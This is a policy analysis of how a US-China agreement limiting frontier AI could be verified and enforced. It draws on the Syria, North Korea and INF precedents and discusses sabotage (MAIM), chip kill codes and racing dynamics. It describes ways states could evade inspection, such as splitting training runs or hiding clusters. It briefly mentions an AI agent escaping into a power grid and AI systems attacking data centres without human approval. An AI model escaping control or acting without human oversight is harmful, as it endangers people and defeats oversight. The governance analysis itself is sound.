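Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons for destruction. The United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished* reports that a senior UN official told the Security Council in July 2023 that the declaration still had unexplained gaps and could not be considered complete. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Syria had 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that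 might have been involved in the weapons program.

In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from Syria's old government told the new authorities about one location, and inspectors went there after receiving security assurances, according to OPCW (2026). Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported in November that inspectors and the new authorities had since found large quantities of lethal weapons that Assad never declared. Inspectors had rightly doubted Syria for a decade, but they could prove it only after the government changed.

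*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. An inspection could have tested the claims about those three sites, but it could not have shown that the rest of the country was free of chemical weapons.

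Inspections that find nothing may not rule out a covert AI project. Suppose that two alarms have raised the chance of a project to 77%, that it is equally likely to be at any of ten sites, and that an inspection has a 90% chance of finding it if it is there. A clean inspection of one site lowers the chance of a project only to 75%. If inspectors visit all ten sites and find nothing, the chance is still 25%, up from 5% before the first alarm. It is higher still if the project could be at a site that isn't on the list.

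A clean inspection lowers suspicion more when the evidence points to a particular site. If officials were 90% sure that any covert project would be at the site they inspected, finding nothing there would cut the chance that one exists from 77% to 39%. An accuser should therefore state in advance which site it suspects and what it expects inspectors to find. Otherwise it can respond to every clean inspection by naming another site.

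### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't accept inspections until 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several years, and American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon where it appeared to have hidden waste from the process. A sample of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

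The dispute then moved quickly:

| Date in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requests a special inspection of the two sites |
| 25 February | The agency's board, having seen satellite images, gives North Korea a month to comply |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty |
| 1 April | The board finds North Korea in breach and reports it to the UN Security Council |
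| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect |

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, but the deal put off the disputed inspections for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the inspectors never got the samples they had asked for. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

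The IAEA reached its finding 51 days after Blix's request without proving that North Korea had hidden any plutonium. North Korea had refused access, so the agency couldn't confirm that the country's declaration was complete, and this was enough for a finding. An AI agreement could use a similar rule, making it a breach to withhold the records or access needed to explain a serious discrepancy. The accused could then not prevent a finding by hiding the evidence. But the finding would establish only that the accused had failed to cooperate, and others would still have to guess what it was hiding.

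The case also supports the use of accounting. North Korea's declaration didn't match the chemistry of its own samples, much as a data centre's declared work might not match what its chips could have done. The mismatch gave inspectors a specific question, which a satellite image of an unexplained building doesn't always do.

### The Russian missile dispute

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When American intelligence later suspected that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the ban, the treaty no longer gave the United States the right to send inspectors.

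American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and for years said the Americans hadn't made clear which missile they meant. American officials didn't publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

Russia's alleged violation of the INF Treaty combined tests that could each look legal. The treaty allowed a longer-range test from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. A developer could similarly split a forbidden training run into pieces that each stayed below the threshold. Inspectors would then have to show that the pieces were part of the same run.

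Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign officers near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell how far the missile would fly by looking at it on the ground. Similarly, if a participant offered to let inspectors count the chips in a suspected data centre, they couldn't tell from the count what those chips had been computing.

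The INF Treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, which met over Russia's 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017. But the commission consisted of the treaty's members and couldn't rule against one of them, so the United States had to persuade its allies instead. NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018, after the Netherlands said that it had confirmed the violation independently. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty ended that August, six years after the first private complaint, without any neutral body having ruled on the accusation.

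### Who could demand access in the United States or China?

The process would move much faster than this under the MIRI draft. If the council agreed immediately after the five days allowed for an explanation, inspectors could be at the site on the sixth day. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that a worried government would wait for a ruling before acting on its own. It is probably fast enough to stop a cheat from gaining a lead that takes months to build, but not to stop a single training run. In five days, 10,000 H100s at half their full speed could do more than twice the computation the draft allows for a run.

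Officials from another party may watch the site while they wait for access, and may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and the draft makes this easier by providing for lists of acceptable people drawn up in advance. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

The biggest weakness of the MIRI draft is its voting rule. An inspection goes ahead only if the whole council agrees, and no rule in the draft excludes the accused from voting. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, and the accused has no vote. China and the United States could therefore each use the draft's rule to veto an inspection on their own territory or a finding that they had broken the agreement. The procedure would work much better against a third country that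 both of them suspected.

A country that refuses access after the council has approved an inspection breaks the agreement, but the draft sets no specific penalty. If its members agreed, the council could order more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up AI hardware. In an emergency, a party with credible evidence of a violation may also act on its own, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would therefore judge the other, as in the INF case.

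If a council of two copied the convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused can vote, nobody could block a request, and every challenge inspection between the two countries would go ahead. The limit of 20 a year would be the only protection against abuse. Both governments might find that hard to accept, given the secrets inspectors could see. Adding other countries to the council would provide some neutral votes, but the two rivals would have to trust those countries.

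Consensus rules are common in treaties between two powers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the commission that oversaw the START nuclear treaties, in which American and Russian officials decided by consensus. The commission couldn't make Russia accept inspections when Russia stopped allowing them in 2023.

In Daley's warning agreement, the joint secretariat that checks the records would itself ask for access if it found a discrepancy. This avoids the problem at the OPCW, whose staff have to wait for a government to make an accusation. A routine request from a joint body is also easier to accept than one from a rival.

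The secretariat would still need officials from both countries to approve its requests, or a rule that let it proceed without their approval. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process but sets no deadlines and does not say who would judge ambiguous evidence. To narrow the arguments beforehand, he suggests that American and Chinese experts test the monitoring methods together, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater might behave, and publish how often the methods fail. Officials facing a real alarm would then at least have error rates that both sides had helped to measure.

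The inspecting body will need money that a suspected party can't withhold. Reuters reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid its full share, and that it might have to pause its work in Syria. Under the MIRI draft, the council's members would fund the technical body, so at first all of its money would come from the two countries it was most likely to investigate.

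### Accusing without exposing the source

An accuser often knows more than it can safely say. If American officials told China that they had intercepted a message from a hidden data centre, China would learn how to stop the next interception. If they described a document that only six people had seen, they might get an informant killed. But an accusation without evidence is easy to deny, as the early years of the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile showed.

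An accuser can protect its source by giving inspectors a place to look without explaining how it chose the location. Inspectors then collect their own evidence, which everyone can discuss openly. A government can also look for a less sensitive source that supports the same conclusion. If an informant reveals the location of a hidden cluster, for example, a commercial satellite image of its cooling equipment may be enough to justify a visit. In 1993, the United States let the IAEA board see satellite images that it would normally have kept secret, and the board voted for the inspection three days later.

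An accuser can also share different amounts of evidence with different audiences. American officials say they privately gave Russia the missile's designation and details of its test history, but they never published the flight data. For AI, Daley suggests a panel of experts whom both sides trust. The panel would keep sensitive methods secret but release its conclusions and how certain it was of them. This could help persuade third countries, though an accuser would probably still hold back its best sources.

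The MIRI draft gives its technical body seriously conflicting duties. The body must protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese site would therefore go to China, and so might a report from a Chinese engineer. Scher and colleagues' promise of asylum wouldn't help an engineer whose government read the report first. The draft needs an exception for evidence against the country that would receive it.

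Inspectors could also disguise the reason for a visit by choosing some sites at random every year. A participant then couldn't be sure whether a visit was prompted by a tip or by random selection. This would use up some inspections on sites that nobody suspected, but it would protect sources and make each visit less insulting.

### Discouraging false accusations

A government might request an inspection to steal secrets, disrupt a rival's research or create an excuse for leaving the agreement. It would be a mistake to deter this by punishing any accuser whose inspection finds nothing. When the chance of a violation is 30%, seven out of ten inspections will find nothing even if every accuser is honest and every inspection is perfect. Under that rule, states would learn to keep quiet until they were nearly certain, and by then the training might be over.

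Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can be penalized for abusing its right to request an inspection, but not for being mistaken. It has to give the information behind its concern, and after the inspection the Executive Council considers whether the request was an abuse. If it was, the council can consider making the state pay some or all of the cost. A few million dollars wouldn't deter a government that hoped to learn how a frontier model worked, so damage to its credibility would probably be the larger penalty.

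Limiting what an accuser can gain is more promising. Under the convention, the accuser doesn't choose the inspectors, but it may send one observer if the host agrees. If the host refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their report. The host can also protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the convention, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. An accuser who expects to learn only whether the site is legal has little reason to invent a suspicion.

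A yearly limit on inspections also encourages accusers to choose carefully, because each weak request leaves one fewer for a strong case. The right limit depends on how many false alarms the monitoring produces. Twenty inspections a year would be plenty for a country with a handful of suspicious sites, but in the earlier example, where a thousand buildings produced 100 false alarms, officials would have to settle most of them with queries and records.

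### Could the incident channel carry the first question?

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 could be a convenient place to ask about an anomaly. If the question is private, the accused can explain itself without appearing to give in to pressure, and the accuser can drop a mistaken suspicion without embarrassment.

A good precedent is the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first agreements on nuclear missiles. In 1973 American officials noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design, which might have been for extra missiles. When they asked about the silos in the commission, the Soviet side replied that they were for launch control, and American intelligence later concluded that this was true. The United States could check that answer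 with satellites, but there might be no way to check an answer about covert training.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would agree on what counts as an incident, set reporting procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A compliance query needs similar functions. The proposal draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren see the agreement as evidence that the two countries can keep a narrow dialogue going. But China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. A suspicion of covert training could easily arise during a similar break.

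The two governments would also need a shared written record. When they first discussed AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue as a formal result, but the United States had issued no matching statement by the time the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Such ambiguity is tolerable in diplomacy, but in a compliance dispute each side would have to know exactly what the other had asked and answered.

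Compliance queries should probably have their own desk, separate from the emergency line. An official calling to say that an AI agent has escaped into the other country's power grid shouldn't have to wait behind a complaint about missing chips, and the person who answers should have no reason to suspect that the call is an attempt to gather evidence. The channel the two governments have agreed on has no published deadlines for replies, so a government could leave an awkward question unanswered.

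## What can the other parties do about a cheat or an unresolved suspicion?

A government that catches a rival cheating, or gets no convincing answer about a suspicious site, has to decide how hard to respond. The safest responses are slow, and the fastest could restart the AI race or start a war. The table compares these responses for a dispute between the United States and China, using ratings that are rough judgements.

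| Response | Time to take effect | Can the responder undo it? | Cost to the responder | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | Days or weeks, if the host agrees | Yes | Low, unless the host demands the same access | Very low |
| Cutting off chips | Months or years | Yes | Lost sales and retaliation in trade | Low |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Yes | Lost trade | Low to moderate |
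| Resuming development | Weeks or months | Only partly, because the new knowledge remains | A renewed risk of catastrophe | Moderate |
| Withdrawal | Months, if the treaty requires notice | Rarely | Loss of the right to inspect the rival | Moderate |
| Covert sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | No, though the victim can repair the damage | Retaliation in kind | High |
| Armed attack | Hours | No | Possibly a nuclear war | Very high |

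Extra inspections suit an unresolved suspicion because they may clear an innocent party without burdening it much. They are no use against a party that has already refused access.

Cutting off a cheat's supply of new chips works slowly because the cheat keeps the chips it already has. Some new chips also get through. According to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026), the US government believed that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls were supposed to keep out of China. Officials thought the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but weren't sure how DeepSeek had obtained them. China could not cut off an American cheat's chips in the same way, because the United States and its partners control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. China could withhold rare earths instead,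 but that would hurt a much wider range of industries.

Sanctions are more likely to change the behaviour of a small country than of either of these two. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that material pressure will do little to make great powers comply with an agreement unless the parties can switch off each other's chips. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters to a country that expects to keep trading and making deals with the others, but much less to a government that expects a successful violation to bring permanent dominance. A secret violation also does no damage to a country's reputation until someone exposes it.

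### When is a threat to resume believable?

A country can deny a cheat its lead by resuming its own AI development, without anyone else's help. But racing would be dangerous for that country too, so a cheat may doubt its threat to resume.

Gan compares the strategic position a country would recover by resuming with the costs and risks it would add. The threat is believable if

chance of surviving a race × share of control recovered × value of control > extra development cost + extra risk of catastrophe × value of survival

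In the earlier example, a race has a 60% chance of ending without a catastrophe, strategic control is worth 4, and resuming recovers half of it. The left side is therefore 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2. On the right, development costs 0.6 more than waiting. Resuming also raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is a loss of 0.2 because survival is valued at 1. The right side totals 0.8, which is less than 1.2, so the country would resume.

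If a race had more than a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe and nothing else changed, the country would do better to let the cheat carry on. A government that is very afraid of racing therefore has the most reason to want an agreement but can't convincingly threaten to race if the other side breaks it. A government that sees no risk of catastrophe could easily make that threat believable, since the two sides of the comparison would be 2.0 and 0.6. But it would also give up little to get an agreement.

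A country in the lead might not have to race at full speed. In Gan's model of AI progress, a leader that restarts before its rival catches up will stay ahead if it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. The follower in the main example relies so heavily on copying that the leader could stay ahead with about 0.9% of its compute, compared with 50% in a full race. With 0.5%, it would lose its lead after about 20 months.

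A small restart would give the leader time to investigate, and would be easier to call off than a full race. But the rival would still be closing the gap, leaving the leader less time to deal with the next surprise. A small restart also wouldn't help a country whose rival was nearly level or did most of its own research.

### Leaving the agreement

A country that has lost faith in an agreement can withdraw, as the United States did from the INF Treaty. Finke reviewed existing weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly set out how one party can leave, often by giving notice and citing "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. Those events need not be a violation. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the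 country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and rogue states.

Finke recommends an AI agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

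Four months is too long to wait before resuming after a violation is discovered. In Gan's example, that delay would cut how long cooperation holds from 18.9 months to about four. An agreement therefore needs a separate rule for breaches. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already allows a country to suspend a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other party, but an unanswered question about a suspicious building isn't proof of a breach. The agreement could state what a party may do while such a question remains open, for example by allowing a small, declared restart that must stop once inspectors have had access.

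Finke points out that a fixed end date is risky because developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing to expand.

### The case for sabotage

A country that doesn't dare to race could try to disable the cheat's project instead, a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja defended it later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

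Hendrycks and Khoja assume, as Katzke and Futerman do, that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower its rivals. The rivals would therefore want to stop the project before it succeeded, and at present they probably could. Frontier training happens in huge data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A state that tried to protect its data centres, AI companies and chip supply would fall behind in the race.

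Under MAIM, a state attacks pre-emptively and only has to stop the project, so the attack can succeed even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to discuss red lines, agree on steps for escalation, and let each other see enough to avoid mistakes. They expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections and to help enforce an eventual agreement.

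One advantage of enforcing a treaty through sabotage is that it can remove a cheat's lead without requiring anyone else to build a dangerous system, so even a government that is terrified of racing could threaten sabotage.

### Finding the target and knowing when to strike

A covert project is the hardest kind to sabotage, because a state can't disable a data centre it hasn't found. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about huge, hot buildings applies to openly run frontier projects, but a covert one might have 10,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building.

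Even a project in plain view can be hard to judge. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company build it cheaply. A state could miss such a breakthrough, or it could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. Arnold worries that each side might strike first because it expects the other to.

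Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce the danger. This is a fair defence if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it is weaker under an agreement, where a worried state could first try an inspection or a small restart, neither of which is an attack.

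MAIM's red lines are also vague. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists this as one of the ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, along with poor visibility and uncertainty about who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react.

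Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. A treaty would provide clearer lines, such as an unregistered cluster or a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would be difficult to prove that someone had crossed one.

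Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well try. With Gan's payoffs, a cheat would get 1.9 if sabotage returned it to the position it would have had by complying, minus the extra cost of its secret programme, compared with 1.0 if its rival resumed the race. The chance of detection needed to deter it would therefore rise from 32% to 54%.

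Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop the project. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

However, better protection could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would risk nuclear war. The paper also expects that efficient algorithms and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, which would leave no large targets to sabotage.

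A mistaken strike could easily do more harm than missing a covert project. If it were ten times as harmful, a government should be more than 91% sure before attacking. In the last section's example, two independent alarms put the probability of a covert project at only 77%. That would be more than enough to justify an inspection, but a government that bombed on that evidence would hit a data centre with no covert project almost one time in four.

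### Why a renewed race could be faster

An agreement may collapse even if nobody cheats on a large scale. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%, or nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. They put the chance that a covert project overtakes the declared ones at about 20%. One of them thinks a breakdown would be slightly less bad on average than a successful covert project, but considers breakdown the larger danger because it is much more likely. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar agreements to test them against.

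If countries keep building data centres during a slowdown, they will have far more compute when it ends. Tom Davidson works out the consequences in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so

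speed-up by 2033 = 5² = 25

speed-up by 2040 = 5⁴ = 625

An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure is especially uncertain because it assumes the same fivefold gain continues through a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, suggested in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about a month in 2033. Even a month would be too short for most of the responses in the table.

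A defector could also immediately use new methods that the agreement forbids, because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, including those too dangerous to use.

Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let software advance slowly. If that agreement collapsed, countries would have to spend time building before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Davidson accepts that algorithms would leak to covert projects more easily than chips, but argues that governments could always allow more data centres later and would find it very hard to destroy existing ones.

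### Giving each side control of the other's chips

Plan A deals with the extra compute by making it easy to destroy. Kokotajlo recommends using two methods together. New American chips would stop working unless they received regular codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If a rival's troops came to seize a site, the staff would destroy the chips first. Sending troops to one of these sites would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington.

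Each country would also keep a reserve of roughly as many chips as it had before the agreement. If everything else were destroyed, the balance of compute would return to about where it started.

A country that shut down its rival's chips would have to expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo wants the consequence to be this severe so that no country shuts down another's chips over a tariff. Governments would settle lesser disputes by ordinary pressure, including trade restrictions.

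*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the gap between ordinary pressure and total destruction, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Two governments that disagreed about whether a new training method was safe would have no procedure for settling the dispute, and the critic doubts that either would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better arrangement, but thought even this one would be better than no agreement.

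Davidson mainly worries that the victim of a violation wouldn't use its power to destroy the cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and join the race.

Destruction would also leave China weaker. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but its reserve would be a tenth the size of the American one. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then could make up most of their economies.

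Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not go through with it, but argues that they would hold back only if they thought things would probably turn out well, in which case the danger would be smaller than it is today. That is not very reassuring. If losing its data centres meant losing 40% of everything a country valued, the country would have reason to tolerate a project with almost a 40% chance of destroying all of it. The more its economy came to depend on AI, the greater the risk it would accept.

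Governments might also use this power too readily. The critic who asked about the Cuban Missile Crisis notes that radar can show when a missile has been launched, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might shut down everyone's chips to gain an advantage, and an unstable leader might do so for no good reason. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that deliberately making data centres vulnerable would produce stability. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when both have their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that many would welcome the influence.

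Davidson suggests that parties could avoid hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human first. This would also remove the last chance to notice a false alarm before an attack.

Withholding codes is a better response than bombing because a country can start sending them again. It could also withhold only some of them. China might stop a tenth of the new American chips for a month while inspectors investigated, which would be a step between complaining and wrecking both economies. But a government that had secretly disabled the mechanism in its own chips could keep them running while its rival's shut down. The security features in today's chips can't keep out a determined state, so neither government could safely rely on such codes yet.

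## Is an agreement only as safe as its least compliant participant?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a country could sign a safety agreement and carry on in secret through classified programmes or private companies. Sanctions may come too late to stop such a country, and threats and sabotage may fail. Judging an agreement therefore means asking how much safety it would still provide if one participant broke it and got away with it. One possible answer is the weakest-participant bound, the claim that an agreement can make the world no safer than its least compliant participant allows.

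An agreement can be no safer than its least compliant participant allows. A single possible cheat usually doesn't make everyone else's restraint pointless, although people can easily draw that conclusion from this limit.

### Dykes, diseases and asteroids

The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The first is illustrated by Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds the dyke along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful resident provides. In the second, only the best single effort matters.

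| Rule | What sets the level of protection | Example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Everyone's contributions together | Slowing climate change | Common standards for assessing safety |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops AI |
| Best shot | The largest single contribution | Diverting an asteroid | A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe |

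*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the source of the AI examples and treats AI safety as a mixture of all three kinds of public good. The least compliant participant would fully determine how safe an agreement is only if AI safety were purely a weakest-link good. If one country's breakthrough could protect everybody, a careless participant would matter much less.

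Disease eradication is the clearest real case of a weakest link. A disease dies out in a country once enough people are immune. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses the standard formula

share of people who must be immune = 1 − 1 ÷ R₀

where R₀ is the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For polio R₀ is about 6, so a country has to immunise about 83% of its people. The world gets rid of polio only if every country where it circulates reaches that level. A country that immunises 99% can't make up for one that stops at 70%.

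### When weak links make cooperation easier

Hirshleifer's theory is more hopeful than the phrase "weakest link" suggests. He concluded that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more under the best-shot rule. A simple game shows why. Suppose that A and B each decide whether to pay 1 towards a dyke, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both pay:

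| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A doesn't pay** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

B can't free-ride on A's payment, because if only A pays, the water comes in on B's side and floods them both. This is another stag hunt, and A should pay if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pay too. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. With ten residents, A needs at least a 50% chance that all nine others will pay, so each must be about 93% likely to do so.

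Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules on volunteers. The results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved one after another. When players chose at the same time, without seeing each other's decisions, they made only partial progress towards the outcome it recommends. This fits the game above, where a player has no reason to hold back after seeing the other contribute, but might do so if they have to guess. The result also modestly supports verification, which lets governments see some of each other's choices before committing further.

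The comparison with AI breaks down because the volunteers weren't competing for dominance. A resident of Anarchia who skimps on the dyke saves a little money but gets flooded. A state that cheats on an AI agreement may hope for a decisive lead, and it runs less risk of catastrophe than it would in a race (20% instead of 40% in Gan's example) because everyone else is holding back. An AI agreement could therefore be only as safe as its least compliant participant, as the dyke is only as good as its weakest section, without giving participants the same incentive to do their part.

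Barrett found a related temptation in disease control. As other countries vaccinate, fewer infections cross the border, so the last country has less reason to eliminate the disease at home. It also considers only its own benefit, although eliminating the disease there would rid the whole world of it. Barrett's model therefore includes cases in which eradication is worth the cost but countries won't achieve it through coordination alone, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

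The weakest participant may also want to do better but be unable to. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) explains that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. Other governments were slow to provide it, even though Barrett estimates the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost. During the programme's first seven years, cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year. An AI agreement could have the same problem with a participant that obeyed every limit but was bad at making its systems safe.

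### The part that is true

Suppose that an AI catastrophe in any country would harm everyone. The world then comes through only if every project avoids one. If the risks are independent,

joint survival = A's chance of avoiding catastrophe × B's chance × the chance for each other project

The world's chance of surviving every project can't exceed its chance of surviving the most dangerous one, because surviving them all includes surviving that one. This is true whether or not the risks are independent.

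Suppose, for illustration, that a party that complies has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a party that races, openly or in secret, has a 30% chance:

| Situation | Calculation | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.98 × 0.98 | 96% |
| A complies, B certainly cheats and succeeds | 0.98 × 0.70 | 69% |
| Both race | 0.70 × 0.70 | 49% |

If B is certain to cheat, the chance of joint survival can't exceed 70%, however careful A is. But A's restraint still raises that chance from 49% to 69%, because cutting A's risk from 30% to 2% multiplies joint survival by 1.4 whatever B does. On Anarchia, by contrast, building up the higher stretch of dyke would achieve nothing.

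That gain depends on the two projects' risks being independent, although the ceiling doesn't. Suppose both racers use the same training methods, and a hidden flaw in those methods would ruin both projects or neither. The world then survives a race 70% of the time, and A's restraint adds nothing if B is certain to cheat, so the pessimistic reading of the bound is right in this case. Developers copy one another's methods, so their risks are probably partly shared.

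The bound can also be too optimistic, because it ignores the number of projects. Ten compliant parties, each with a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, would together have only an 82% chance. One party that cheats successfully adds about as much risk as 18 compliant parties. Limiting the number of frontier projects could therefore reduce risk as much as some of the inspections do.

### A cheat who may not try, or may not succeed

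Nobody who is deciding whether to sign an agreement knows that the other side will cheat. Suppose that B has a 10% chance of trying, and that an attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. B then has a 5% chance of becoming a successful cheat. If inspectors stop the failed attempts before they add any danger,

B's chance of avoiding catastrophe = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 96.6%

joint survival = 0.98 × 0.966 ≈ 95%

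The bound still holds, but with a 5% chance of successful cheating, the ceiling on joint survival is 96.6%, not 70%. The stronger claim is wrong because it uses the risk from the worst thing a participant might do instead of that participant's overall risk. Perfect compliance would add 47 percentage points to joint survival compared with a race. About two-fifths of that gain remains if the participant is certain to cheat, and 97% remains if the chance of successful cheating is 5%.

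The result gets somewhat worse under less convenient assumptions:

| Change to the example | Joint survival |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| A is as likely to cheat as B | 93% |
| Every failed attempt sets off a race | 92% |
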